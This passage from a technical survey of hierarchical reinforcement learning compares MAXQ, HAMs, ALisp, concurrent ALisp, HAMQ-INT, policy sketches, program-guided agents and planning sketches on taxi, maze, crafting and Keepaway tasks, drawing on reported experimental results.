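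The third condition is much harder to meet when rewards are discounted. The taxi's starting square affects how long Get takes, and so how much the later reward is discounted, even though it doesn't affect where Get ends. Dietterich therefore considers MAXQ less effective in problems with discounting.

Together, the conditions greatly reduce what the agent has to store for the taxi task:

| Values for | Without state abstraction | With state abstraction |
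|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Splitting the values among subtasks requires more than four times the 3,000 entries that plain Q-learning stores, and only state abstraction brings the total below 3,000. Dietterich proves that MAXQ-Q still converges to a recursively optimal policy when the abstractions meet his conditions.

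The conditions can fail for features that seem irrelevant. Suppose the taxi uses fuel and loses 20 points if it runs out. The reward for a driving move then depends on the fuel level, so Navigate can't ignore fuel, even though deciding when to refuel seems like Root's job. Dietterich has the designer split the reward by hand, assigning the cost of each move to the driving actions and the penalty for an empty tank to Root. He found this easy in the problems he studied, but it gives the designer more to specify correctly.

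### Experiments on three small problems

Dietterich tested MAXQ-Q on three grid problems, using tables rather than neural networks. On the first, the harder taxi task, MAXQ-Q with state abstraction learned roughly twice as fast as plain Q-learning. The comparison was reasonably fair, since he tuned each method separately to match his best hand-written policy in as few steps as possible.

The second problem was a 10×10 maze that Kaelbling introduced in 1993, with a random start and a random goal in each trial. The hierarchy uses 12 landmarks. The agent travels from landmark to landmark until it reaches the one nearest the goal, and then goes to the goal. Averaged over 100 runs, MAXQ-Q with state abstraction converged about three times as fast as plain Q-learning. Without state abstraction, MAXQ-Q was much slower than plain Q-learning.

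One likely reason for that slowness is that the agent can't judge whether a subtask is worth calling until it has learned to do that subtask reasonably well. Table size can't explain it, because MAXQ needs 12,760 values in this maze even without abstraction, while plain Q-learning needs 40,000. Plain Q-learning also found better routes, about one step shorter on average than the best MAXQ could achieve, even when the MAXQ agent could abandon a subtask partway through.

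For the third problem, Dietterich took Parr and Russell's maze and tried to express their HAM as a MAXQ hierarchy, but he couldn't translate all of it. One of their machines gets around an obstacle by attempting one step back and then five steps sideways. A MAXQ subtask has no internal state and can't count steps, so he replaced the machine with a subgoal of being at least one square back and three squares to the side.

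The subtask for leaving a hallway had a different problem. It was supposed to end when the agent reached an intersection, but the agent had just come from one. Unless the designer specifies a different intersection, the quickest way to complete the subtask is to step back. This is the two-exit problem in a less artificial setting. The HAM did not need the extra condition, because going back does not help the agent reach the final goal.

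MAXQ-Q converged about 10 times faster than plain Q-learning in this maze, even though its subtasks could ignore almost nothing. It stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for plain Q-learning and the 4,300 that Parr reported for his method. Since compact storage can't be the main reason for the speedup, the obvious candidate is the restrictions on behaviour. But the two learners also explored in different ways, and Dietterich chose MAXQ-Q's initial values carefully, so the hierarchy may not account for the whole factor of 10. He did not know whether MAXQ-Q had reached a recursively optimal policy, but he was sure that his hand-written policy, which used information about the context of each subtask, was better than any such policy.

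### Can pseudo-rewards repair the gap?

The designer could fix the two-exit example with pseudo-rewards, but the right ones are the values of the two exits under the best policy, which she was relying on the learner to find. If she gives exit A a pseudo-reward of −10 and exit B one of −2, the learner compares −13 with −7 and chooses B. Dietterich notes that in a similar maze, the right pseudo-rewards make the recursively optimal policy hierarchically optimal.

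Rougher knowledge may be enough for her. From the starting square, the robot will choose exit B as long as B's pseudo-reward is more than 2 points higher than A's. But for the whole room, the difference should be 8. A huge penalty on exit A doesn't work either. From a square 1 step from A and 10 steps from B, the route through A takes 11 steps and the route through B takes 12, but the penalty would send the robot through B.

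Bad pseudo-rewards can make the recursively optimal policy worse than the hierarchically optimal one by any amount. In Dietterich's example, the square in front of one of a room's doors carries a large penalty, but the designer's pseudo-rewards force the robot through that door anyway. The gap between the two policies then depends on the size of the penalty.

In his experiments, Dietterich gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to endings that achieved the subtask's goal and a large negative one, such as −100, to all others. This worked well, but he found it easy to make mistakes in defining the goals. For example, if the goal of the subtask for a second room is to leave that room, the robot may go back to the first room, leave it again, and repeat this forever.

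Another solution is to replace "leave the room" with two subtasks, "leave by A" and "leave by B", and let Root choose between them. The agent then learns that their values are −13 and −7 respectively. The designer must realise that the choice of exit might matter, but she needn't know which exit is better. But the agent has more subtasks to learn and more choices to explore at Root.

Dean and Lin (1995) proposed a way for the computer to correct the designer's guesses. The computer solves the whole problem with the initial pseudo-rewards, replaces them with the values it has calculated for each exit, and solves the problem again. In the two-exit example, initial guesses of 0 lead the robot to exit A. The first solution shows that the goal is 10 steps from A and 2 from B, so in the next round the robot uses B. According to Dietterich, Dean and Lin proved that this process converges to a hierarchically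 optimal policy, but because it solves the problem repeatedly, it isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

Dietterich suggests making these corrections during learning, each time a subtask ends. If the subtask ignores some features, its pseudo-rewards become averages over situations that differ only in those features. Suppose the goal is 10 steps from exit A and 2 from exit B on half of all trips, and 2 from A and 10 from B on the rest. If "leave the room" ignores the goal, both pseudo-rewards settle at about −6, and the robot always uses exit A because it is nearer. Its trips take 13 or 5 steps, for an average of 9. A robot that took the goal into account would use B on the first kind of trip and A on the second, averaging 6 steps.

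## What does a full programming language add?

The HAM that Parr and Russell wrote for their maze has 37 machines. Some of these repeat each other, because the robot travels in four directions and needs a separate hallway machine for each. In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2000), Andre and Russell added some ordinary programming-language features to HAMs and wrote a program for the same maze with only 7 machines.

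### Parameters, memory, interrupts and aborts

Andre and Russell's main example is Deliver–Patrol, a task with 38,400 states in which a robot delivers mail in a building and patrols when there is none to deliver. Mail appears in one room, and the robot must take it to the right place. Other rewards occasionally appear at four locations, A, B, C and D. The robot can drive fast and risk a collision, or drive slowly and collect its rewards later. It also has to recharge its battery before it is stranded and clean its camera lens before the dirt makes it crash.

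Four additions to the language make this robot easier to program:

- A parameter is a value that one machine passes to another. A single machine Walk($d$), where $d$ is a direction, can replace WalkNorth, WalkSouth, WalkEast and WalkWest.
- A memory variable stores a value for later use. The delivery routine, for example, saves a value that the navigation routine has recorded and later passes it back as a destination.
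- An interrupt suspends a routine when some condition becomes true, runs another routine and then resumes the first. The robot's top machine has one for cleaning the lens. In a plain HAM, the designer would have to add a check for dirt after every state of every machine.
- An abort also responds to a condition, but the suspended routine does not resume. The robot drops whatever it is doing when its battery runs low.

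The resulting language is called the programmable HAM. The Deliver–Patrol program needs 9 machines in this language and 63 as a plain HAM, and many of the 63 are also much larger. A plain HAM can only imitate the new features by adding machine states, with up to one copy of a routine for each combination of parameter values, memory contents, and active interrupts or aborts. A routine whose parameters are one of four directions and one of two speeds, and which uses a memory variable with five possible values, could need 40 copies.

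The theorems about HAMs still hold. Parameters and memory become part of the joint state, so the program and the task again form an SMDP, and HAMQ-learning converges to the best completion. Andre and Russell require a finite number of memory variables, each with a finite set of values.

### The robot that stopped patrolling

The Deliver–Patrol program leaves few decisions to the learner:

| | Plain Q-learning | With the program |
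|---|---|---|
| Where the agent decides | 38,400 states | 7,816 choice points |
| Q-values to learn | 307,200 | 15,800 |

The agent has about a fifth as many places to decide as in the original task, and about two options at each instead of eight, so the number of Q-values falls by a factor of 19.

Andre and Russell compared three learners over about two million steps, averaging 25 runs and scoring each policy in ten trials of 5,000 steps. One used plain Q-learning, one used the program above, and one used a more complete program that left open only the speed of travel for each activity. They report that Q-learning with a suitable program was far faster than plain Q-learning, but they don't say how many times faster. The 63-machine HAM would have produced the same speedup, since it leaves the same choices open. The richer language saves the programmer work, an advantage Andre and Russell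 compare to that of Java over wiring up Boolean circuits.

The designers wrote the program assuming that the robot should patrol A, B, C and D whenever there was no mail, but the trained robot waited in the mail room instead. The chosen rewards penalised late deliveries so heavily that waiting for the next item was optimal.

This was possible because the program left the choice of route open. The patrol routine called the navigation routine, Nav, with a destination, and the agent made choices inside Nav that kept it in the mail room. Andre and Russell describe this as "retargeting" the routine. Nav was meant to take the agent to the destination, but the machine only determined which moves were available and when the routine ended. HAMQ-learning finds the best policy that the program permits, and this program allowed the agent to wait in the mail room.

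In a further experiment, Andre and Russell changed the program to prevent loitering. Nav then navigated, as its name suggested, and the agent patrolled as the designers wanted, but the policy it learned earned less reward than the optimal one.

Andre and Russell use this case to distinguish two ways of constraining an agent. A subgoal gives a routine its own standard of success, such as arriving at the destination. Structure only limits the available choices, which the agent judges by their effect on the whole task. This gives the agent more flexibility, but the results may be "surprising". If the reward includes everything the designer cares about, the robot's waiting shows that her plan was mistaken. If she wanted the patrol for some other reason, such as deterring burglars, she has left that reason out of both the reward and the program. Andre and Russell suggest a debugging cycle in which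 the designer examines the learned behaviour and adjusts the program.

### ALisp and the reward after a subroutine ends

Andre and Russell next moved from machines to a programming language, ALisp, which is Lisp with added commands for open choices. It allows recursion and complex data structures. A routine for driving the taxi is a short loop that chooses a direction and moves until the taxi reaches its target. The joint state now includes the program's position in the code, its memory and its run-time stack.

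This internal state can make values easier to learn. Russell points out that "while navigating to $(x,y)$" is a fact about the program, not the world. A designer can use the distance to the destination as a rough guide to value only if the agent's state includes the destination.

Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, addressed the trade-off that had led Dietterich to accept recursive optimality. They wanted subroutines to ignore irrelevant features of the state and still take account of what happens after they end. ALisp does this by splitting the value of a choice $u$ in joint state $\omega$ into three parts:

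$$Q(\omega,u) = Q_r(\omega,u) + Q_c(\omega,u) + Q_e(\omega,u)$$

The first two parts match MAXQ's. $Q_r$ is the expected reward while $u$ is running, and $Q_c$ is the expected reward from when $u$ finishes until the current subroutine ends. ALisp adds a third part, $Q_e$, which is the expected reward after the subroutine ends.

In the two-exit example, suppose that the subroutine "leave the room" chooses between walking to exit A and walking to exit B:

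| Choice | $Q_r$ | $Q_c$ | $Q_e$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to exit A | −3 | 0 | −10 | −13 |
| Walk to exit B | −5 | 0 | −2 | −7 |

$Q_c$ is 0 because the subroutine ends as soon as the robot reaches an exit. Based on the totals, the agent chooses B, the hierarchically optimal exit. Without $Q_e$, it would choose A, as it does under MAXQ.

The split also saves memory, because each part can ignore different features. Take the room with 25 squares and ten possible goals. A single table needs a value for every combination of square, goal and exit, which is $25 \times 10 \times 2 = 500$ values. The reward collected on the way to an exit doesn't depend on the goal, so $Q_r$ needs only $25 \times 2 = 50$ values. Without discounting, the reward after leaving doesn't depend on where the robot started, so $Q_e$ needs only $2 \times 10 = 20$. The agent can store 70 values instead of 500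 and still choose the right exit for every goal.

Andre and Russell tested the method on two variants of the taxi task. They report that state abstraction and hierarchical optimality let the agent learn better policies faster, and that the agent could transfer learned skills from one variant to the other.

### What it costs to look beyond the subroutine

$Q_e$ is small in the two-exit room because little happens after the subroutine ends. In a longer task, it covers everything the agent does from then on. For a taxi that serves one passenger after another, the $Q_e$ of turning north includes the fares of all future passengers, so it can depend on most features of the state. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) describes the resulting dilemma. An agent that ignores $Q_e$ may behave badly, but learning $Q_e$ may take a great deal of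 experience.

Sometimes the agent can safely ignore $Q_e$. Whichever way the taxi drives to Red, it ends up there with everything else unchanged, so $Q_e$ is the same for every direction and cannot affect which is best. If the taxi uses fuel, $Q_e$ can differ between directions, because a longer route leaves less in the tank.

When a choice does affect how the subroutine ends, Marthi and colleagues let the agent calculate $Q_e$. The parent routine's Q-values already measure how good each ending is, so the subroutine only has to learn how likely each of its choices is to lead to each ending. In the two-exit room, the parent's values for the exits are −10 and −2, and the subroutine learns which exit each choice leads to. The parent's values serve the same purpose as MAXQ's pseudo-rewards, but the agent learns them, so the designer doesn't have to guess them.

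Marthi and colleagues tested this on a 6×6 grid with two waiting passengers, a task with 15,552 states. Some passengers pay more generously than others. After each delivery, the episode either ends or continues with new passengers and the taxi where it is. A generous passenger going to a remote corner is therefore worth less than one would think from the fare alone.

The learner that ignored $Q_e$ accepted such passengers too often and settled on a slightly suboptimal policy. Calculating $Q_e$ from the probabilities of different endings worked slightly better than learning it directly, even though neither learner ignored any features when estimating it. The curves average only 10 runs, so the small difference between these two learners may not be reliable.

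The benefit was larger when Marthi and colleagues added traffic, with ten possible levels. Heavy traffic means a toll for each passenger, and the level changes after each delivery regardless of what the taxi does. Future tolls therefore reduce the value of both passengers equally, so the agent can ignore them when comparing the two. A learner that used this fact learned as quickly as it had without traffic, while one that did not use it learned to drive but had trouble learning which passenger to choose.

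However, the designer has to tell the algorithm which features a subroutine cannot affect, and she can get this wrong. For example, if traffic changes at every time step, the length of a trip affects the traffic at the end of it. Marthi and colleagues handled that case with a further decomposition based on elapsed time. They found no exact and compact solution for a map with both changing traffic and dangerous cliffs, where the best route to a passenger can depend on the traffic. They expected larger problems to require approximations.

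### Controlling several things at once

So far the agent has controlled a single robot or taxi. In a strategy game it may control many peasants, each of which gathers gold or wood. In *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Marthi, Russell and colleagues (2005) call the things an agent controls at the same time "effectors". They argue that a designer can best express her knowledge of such problems in a program with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. Their language for writing these programs is concurrent ALisp.

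Russell's slides show that the program needs little change to control several peasants instead of one. In the version for one peasant, the top routine repeatedly chooses between gathering gold and gathering wood. In the concurrent version, the top routine waits until a peasant is free, then starts a thread in which that peasant gathers gold or wood. The routines for walking, gathering and returning to base are the same.

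The number of possible joint decisions grows exponentially with the number of peasants, much faster than the program does. Each peasant has seven actions (four moves, picking up, dropping off and doing nothing), so 15 peasants have $7^{15}$, or about 4.7 trillion, joint actions. When several threads reach choice points together, the agent has to make a joint choice, because decisions that are good separately may make two peasants collide. The program reduces a walking peasant's options to the four moves and standing still, but if all 15 are walking, there are still $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion, joint choices.

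Learning from the total reward causes a separate problem. If one peasant brings back gold while another stands idle, the reward raises the agent's estimate for the whole joint choice, including the decision to stand idle. Russell describes learning as "hopelessly slow" when there are many peasants. The three-part split no longer works either, since the threads may be in different subroutines that end at different times.

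The solution, which Russell credits to his work with Zimdars in 2003, is to divide the reward among the threads. A peasant's thread receives a reward only when that peasant drops off resources or collides with another. The value of a joint choice is then a sum with one term for each of the $n$ threads:

$$Q(\omega,u) = Q_1(\omega,u) + Q_2(\omega,u) + \cdots + Q_n(\omega,u)$$

Here $Q_j$ is the expected total reward for thread $j$ after joint choice $u$. The idle peasant's term no longer rises when someone else delivers gold. The agent can also again split each term by subroutine and ignore features that are irrelevant to that thread.

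The threads learn with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose update uses the next choice the agent actually makes. Ordinary Q-learning would update each thread using the joint choice with the highest value for that thread, so the thread's estimate would be too high whenever the agent made a different joint choice. According to Russell's slides, the SARSA version reaches a global optimum.

Splitting the value can also make the best joint choice easier to find. Suppose all 15 peasants are so far apart that each term depends on only one peasant's direction. The agent can then pick the best of five options for each peasant separately, comparing 75 values instead of 30 billion combinations. If two peasants are close together, it has to choose their directions together but can still handle the others separately. The saving disappears if every peasant's value depends on what all the others do.

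Marthi and colleagues report that their algorithms can be efficient even with exponentially many joint choices, and they applied them to a complex computer game. Russell compared a plain learner with three learners that used a partial program, on a resource-gathering task with 15 peasants. One kept a single value for the total reward, another split it by thread, and the third split it by both thread and subroutine. He concluded that concurrency makes it harder to credit the right decision, and that dividing the reward among threads solves this. The designer therefore has to supply a suitable division of the reward as well as a program.

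### Values that follow from the program

When one choice leads straight to another with no action in between, Bai and Russell's HAMQ-INT calculates the value of the earlier choice instead of learning it. Their taxi program has this form:

```
Root:
    until the passenger has arrived:
        choose a task: Get or Put

Get:
    Navigate(passenger's square)
    Pickup

Put:
    Navigate(destination)
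    Putdown

Navigate(target):
    until the taxi is on the target square:
        choose a direction: North, East, South or West
        choose a distance: 1 or 2
        drive that distance in that direction
```

Choosing Get, for example, leads straight to the choice of a direction unless the taxi is already on the passenger's square. Such a step changes only the program's state, so chance plays no part. Write $s$ for the environment state, $z$ for the stack, $c$ for the choice and $z'$ for the stack at the next choice point. Then

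$$Q(s,z,c) = \max_{c'} Q(s,z',c')$$

If driving north by one square has a value of 5 and driving north by two squares has a value of 7, the value of choosing North must be 7. For each square and target, ordinary HAMQ-learning stores four values for the directions and eight for the combinations of direction and distance, while HAMQ-INT needs only the eight.

HAMQ-INT also uses new information sooner than ordinary HAMQ-learning. Suppose the value of driving north by two squares rises from 7 to 8. HAMQ-INT immediately uses 8 as the value of North, and also as the value of Get if no other direction is better. With the learning rate of 0.125 that Bai and Russell used, ordinary HAMQ-learning would raise its estimate for North only to 7.125 on the next visit.

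When the agent records a link between two choices, it also records the results of any tests the program ran in between, such as whether the taxi was already on the target square. The link must hold in every state where those tests give the same results, including states the agent has never visited.

On the taxi task, Bai and Russell also compared their method with two versions of MAXQ, and the one with a pseudo-reward for finishing Navigate beat the one without. HAMQ-learning was better than both in the early stages. Some of its advantage over MAXQ came from extra knowledge, because its program already had driving and picking up in the right order. HAMQ-INT and HAMQ-learning can be compared more fairly, since both used the same program.

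In *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Keepaway*, Bai, Russell and Chen had three players run copies of one program at the same time in Keepaway, a football exercise. A player who can kick the ball chooses between passing and holding it. A player who can't kick it goes to intercept it if they can reach it fastest, and otherwise chooses between staying and moving. When any copy reaches a choice, the others wait, and copies that reach choices at the same time make a joint choice. If one player has the ball and the other two are free to move, there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ joint choices, few enough for the players to share a single value function without splitting it by thread.

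Both program structure and coordination mattered in the Keepaway results. Option learners that shared their values did much better than those that each learned alone, and the HAM learners also shared theirs. Bai and colleagues suggest that HAMQ-INT did best because it had fewer values to learn and could apply each link it discovered to an unlimited number of states, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

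### Later use

Twenty years after Parr and Russell introduced HAMs, Bai and colleagues believed that their Keepaway program was the first to apply them to a very complex domain. This is a little surprising, since researchers had already applied concurrent ALisp to a strategy game in 2005, but it suggests that few people had used HAMs outside small test problems.

The original software may have been an obstacle. The public repository *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, which contains ALisp and concurrent ALisp, is written entirely in Common Lisp. Bai and Russell point out that a designer can write a HAM in any modern programming language by adding routines for making choices, executing actions and tracking the stack. Their 2017 code release, *Hierarchical Online Planning and Reinforcement Learning on Taxi*, contains HAMQ-INT and both MAXQ learners in C++, so readers can repeat the taxi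 comparison without learning Lisp.

In his 2013 talk, Russell proposed using partial programs to control an agent's reasoning. An agent that plans by searching a tree of possible futures has to decide which branch to explore next and when to stop and act. A partial program could leave both decisions to reinforcement learning. Russell noted that this is difficult because the search tree is part of the program's state and can grow to any size, and because the agent may perform a very long computation before it receives any reward from the environment. He suggested adding rewards for progress in the computation and organising the reasoning into a hierarchy.

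## How little can the designer specify?

Writing a partial program still takes some programming. A policy sketch takes much less, because it is only an ordered list of named subtasks, with no account of how to carry any of them out. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, tested the idea mainly in a crafting game inspired by Minecraft, where an agent collects raw materials on a grid and takes them to workshops. The game has ten tasks, and the sketches for two of them are:

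- Make a plank: get wood, use toolshed
- Make a stick: get wood, use workbench

The agent receives a reward only for the finished plank or stick. To the learner, "get wood" is an arbitrary symbol, so sketches written as "A, B" and "A, C" would work just as well. Nobody tells it what wood looks like, which actions the subtask involves or when the subtask is complete.

### How a shared name gets its meaning

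The agent has one subpolicy for each name. A subpolicy is a small neural network that takes a description of the current state and gives a probability for each action, including an extra STOP action. The agent runs the subpolicies in the order of the sketch and moves to the next one whenever the current one chooses STOP. Each subpolicy is therefore an option that can start in any state and learns when to end.

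Suppose the agent only makes planks. The "get wood" subpolicy could do the whole job, including the trip to the toolshed, and earn the full reward. This no longer works if the same subpolicy also has to begin the stick task. Its only input is the state, so it can't act differently depending on the task, and if it turns the wood into a plank, none is left for the workbench. Gathering wood and then stopping is useful in both tasks.

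"Get wood" could also stop immediately and leave the gathering to the next subpolicy. The method allows this, but "use toolshed" and "use workbench" would then each have to learn to gather wood. A shared "get wood" subpolicy can learn it from the rewards of both tasks.

The sketch doesn't forbid any action. Its only constraint is that a name must stand for the same subpolicy wherever it appears, which can force a compromise. In the room with two exits, if two tasks share the subpolicy "leave the room" but have goals near different exits, it can't choose the right exit for each task unless the state reveals the goal.

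### Training the subpolicies

After a batch of episodes, the agent adjusts the parameters $\theta_b$ of the subpolicy for each name $b$. An action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ during task $\tau$ contributes a change proportional to

$$\nabla \log \pi_b(a_i|s_i)\,\big(q_i - c_\tau(s_i)\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the discounted reward that followed the action, and $c_\tau(s_i)$ is the estimate from a critic, a function that predicts the reward the agent usually gets from state $s_i$. If the action led to more reward than usual, the change makes that action more likely.

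Each task has its own critic, even though the tasks share subpolicies. Suppose each finished item earns a reward of 1, and from some square the agent usually finishes a plank on the third step and a stick on the eighth. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted rewards are usually $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. A single critic would predict about 0.64 for both. The agent would reinforce whatever it did in plank episodes and discourage whatever it did in stick episodes, even if it acted equally well in both. These errors cancel out on average, but they add noise.

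Some crafting tasks need four or five subtasks in a row, and an agent that acts at random almost never completes one. Andreas and colleagues therefore begin with the shortest sketches. When the average reward on every current task reaches 0.8 out of 1, they allow sketches one subtask longer. The agent also practises more on the tasks it does worse on, choosing each task with probability proportional to 1 minus its average reward. A task with an average reward of 0.5 comes up five times as often as one with 0.9.

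### Results with policy sketches

In the crafting game, Andreas and colleagues compared their method with three others. One trained a single network on all tasks with the sketch as an extra input, one trained a separate network for each task, and the third, option-critic, discovered its own options without sketches. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed after training:

| Method | Trained on all tasks | New task, with sketch | New task, no sketch |
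|---|---|---|---|
| One subpolicy per name | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| Single network with sketch as input | 49% | 1% | – |
| Separate network per task | 44% | – | 1% |
| Option-critic | 47% | – | 42% |

The single network had the same sketches but did little better than the methods without them. The benefit therefore came from tying each name to a reusable subpolicy, not from the sketches alone.

The last two columns show results on two held-out tasks with four-name sketches. When given a sketch, the agent ran its existing subpolicies in the new order without further training. It succeeded 77% of the time, which suggests that most subpolicies had learned the behaviors their names were meant to describe. Without a sketch, the agent used reinforcement learning to find a suitable order for them.

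The method also did best in a maze with locked doors and in a simulation where a four-legged robot walks along a winding cliff path. The robot had to learn to control its joints, but it received small rewards for progress. In all three environments, the method outperformed a neural-network version of a HAM. Andreas and colleagues attribute this to the strong assumptions about rewards and states that HAM methods need. Their own method has no proof comparable to Parr and Russell's, which shows that HAMQ-learning converges to the best permitted policy.

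Both the critics and the order of training affected performance. An agent whose critic predicted the same value for every task and state reached less than half the performance of the full method after 3 million episodes. Starting with short sketches helped, as did practising tasks the agent did poorly on, and doing both worked best.

### Complete programs with undefined words

A policy sketch can't tell the agent to build a bridge only if there is a river. Sun, Wu and Lim (2020), in *Program Guided Agent*, gave an agent complete programs with conditions and loops, but left the meaning of the basic terms to learning. A program looks like this:

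```
if there is a river:
    mine wood
    build a bridge
if the agent has fewer than 3 pieces of iron:
    mine iron
    place iron at (1, 1)
else:
    go to (4, 2)
while there is gold on the map:
    mine gold
```

The agent has three parts. An interpreter, which involves no learning, keeps track of the current line of the program. When the program reaches a test such as "there is a river", a perception network answers it. When it reaches a subtask such as "mine gold", a policy network chooses the actions. The policy network learns from a reward of 1 for completing the entire program. The perception network is trained beforehand on examples with correct answers, which someone or something has to supply.

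Here the agent's task is to complete the program, so it gains nothing by finding a better way to accumulate gold. In a HAM, by contrast, the program is advice about a task with its own reward.

Sun and colleagues trained the agent on 4,000 programs and tested it on 500 new ones and another 500 that were on average twice as long and had more branches. It completed 94.0% of the first set and 91.8% of the second. Networks that had to learn everything from reward, including how to interpret the instructions, completed at most 56.7% and 42.2%, partly because they had neither the interpreter nor the labelled answers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the quality of their architectures. *ProTo* (2021) later outperformed this agent in the same kind of game and handled longer and more complex programs better.

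More recent work reduces the need for labelled answers. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses instructions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about the order of events. The agent learns what the symbols refer to while it learns to act, using only indirect supervision from the environment. In a Minecraft-like grid and a continuous navigation task, both with visual input, it performed almost as well as an agent that was given the correct meanings from the start.

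### Writing the program as the map appears

A designer who uses these methods has to write a sketch or program for every task. This is harder if the agent can see only part of the map, because the program must cover every possible arrangement of the unseen part. In *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments*, Yang, Inala and colleagues (2021) had the agent write the program itself and revise it along the way.

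Their method, model predictive program synthesis, repeats three steps:

1. A generative model, the "hallucinator", guesses several versions of the unseen part of the map.
2. A logical solver looks for a sequence of subtasks that would achieve the goal in as many of these versions as possible.
3. The agent follows the sequence for a fixed number of steps, 20 in the main crafting experiments, and then starts again with what it has seen.

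In one example, the agent's goal is to get a gem. It first guesses that there is one nearby, so its program is just "get gem". After 20 steps it has found no gem and predicts that the only one is behind a stone barrier. Its new program is to collect wood and iron, build an axe, break through the stone and get the gem.

Yang and colleagues compared this agent with an ordinary neural network and with an agent that received a correct program for each map. The table shows the share of test tasks that each completed in time:

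| Environment | Ordinary network | Agent writes the program | Correct program supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 22% | 70% | 76% |
| Box-world (keys in locked boxes) | 85% | 90% | 97% |
| Crafting with a simulated four-legged robot | 12% | 40% | 43% |

The gain was small in box-world, where the ordinary network already did well. Good guesses about the map mattered in the crafting game, where the success rate fell to 48% with random guesses and to 42% when the solver made the most convenient assumptions about unseen areas.

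The designer no longer writes a program for each task, but she must define every subtask precisely. For "get wood", she specifies that the agent moves between connected zones of the map, that the destination zone loses one piece of wood, and that the agent gains one. The agent then receives a reward for each subtask it completes, a reward that policy sketches don't provide. Training also used complete maps to teach the hallucinator and to find correct programs for practice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that having to define subtasks is a limitation, though the definitions serve every task in the same domain.

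In the robot-learning system *SUN* (2026), an agent builds a task program from an instruction, object videos and a library of operators. A controller tests the program, and the agent repairs it if necessary before the system uses it to guide learning.

### Planning sketches

Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, use "sketch" quite differently. Their sketches are for classical planning, which involves no chance. The difficulty there is searching a huge number of states, so the sketch divides the problem into pieces that are easy to search.

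They measure difficulty by "width", which depends on how many facts the search has to track together. A search called IW(1) explores outwards from the starting state and discards any state that doesn't make some fact true for the first time. IW(2) also keeps states that make a new pair of facts true together. In a problem with 100 possible facts, IW(1) expands at most 100 states and IW(2) at most $100^2 = 10{,}000$. IW($k$) finds a shortest solution to any problem whose width is at most $k$.

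Their Delivery problem resembles the taxi task. An agent carries packages, one at a time, to a target square. A rule in the sketch states a condition and how certain features should change. For example,

$$\{u>0\} \mapsto \{u\!\downarrow, H?, p?, t?\}$$

means that if the number of undelivered packages, $u$, is above zero, the next subgoal is any state where $u$ is lower. The question marks allow the other features to change in any way. These are whether the agent holds a package ($H$) and its distances to the nearest package ($p$) and the target ($t$).

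The more rules the designer writes, the less searching remains:

| Rules in the sketch | Width, one package | Width, any number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Unbounded |
| If not holding a package, pick one up | 1 | Unbounded |
| Reduce the number of undelivered packages | 2 | 2 |
| Both of these rules | 1 | 1 |
| Both, plus rules for moving closer to the package or target | 0 | 0 |

At width 0, every subgoal is one step away, so the sketch is a complete policy. When the sketch has less detail, the search fills in the missing steps, but the resulting plan may not be the shortest.

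Bad rules can make the agent repeat the same actions forever. For example, the rules "if holding a package, put it down" and "if not holding one, pick one up" together never end. Bonet and Geffner describe an algorithm, Sieve, that can certify that a set of rules has no such cycles without reference to any particular map. It accepts the two rules in the fourth row because $u$ keeps falling and neither rule lets it rise. Sieve's running time can grow exponentially with the number of features. The theory also assumes deterministic actions, and Bonet and Geffner say it is not yet clear how to extend width to actions with uncertain outcomes.

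A computer can also learn planning sketches. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width*, generate rules from a few problem instances and a chosen limit on width. Aichmüller and Geffner (2024), in *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a neural network to choose the next subgoal. On Delivery with $N$ packages, their agent needed $2N$ searches of width 1 or $N$ searches of width 2, the same as with hand-written rules. But the network doesn't produce readable rules, so a designer has to infer its strategy from its behaviour.

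"Sketch" has other meanings. In program synthesis, it usually means program text with holes for a computer to fill. In *Sketch-to-Skill* (2025), it is a hand-drawn path. A robot gets its first rough policy from this path, and reinforcement learning then improves the policy. In *Action-Sketcher* (2026), it is a set of visual marks that guide a robot's movements. Results about one kind of sketch are not evidence about the others.

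### The work that remains for the designer

Andreas and colleagues argue that policy sketches are easy to produce, even for non-experts, but their experiments didn't test this. A sketch is short, but to write a useful one, the designer has to know which behaviours recur across tasks and give each the same name every time.

If the designer writes "get wood" for one task and "fetch timber" for another, the agent learns the same skill twice. If she writes "use workshop" for both the toolshed and the workbench, the subpolicy has no information about whether the task needs a plank or a stick, so it must fail one of the tasks or waste time making both. A name that appears only once can still work if the meanings of the other names in its sketch are already fixed. For example, "use axe" appears only in the sketch for getting a gem, but the four names before it are the sketch for making an axe. Andreas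 and colleagues used a favourable vocabulary, since "get wood" appears in eight of their ten crafting sketches.

Even a recurring behaviour may work less well when transferred to a new problem. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case that favours transfer, because only local information matters once a subtask has begun. Its example is a vertical corridor that appears in three grid problems. Unlike the best exit from the two-exit room, the best way along the corridor doesn't depend on the rest of the problem, so an agent can learn it in one problem and reuse it in another.

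Recent robotics research also uses ordered subtasks, but often with much more information about each one than its name. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), every skill in the list comes with its own reward, policy and model of its effects. Other systems learn from recorded demonstrations and need to know which subtask the robot was performing at each moment. *SAGE* (2025) describes labelling every frame as a significant manual effort, so it has people label a small selection of frames and uses those to label the rest automatically.

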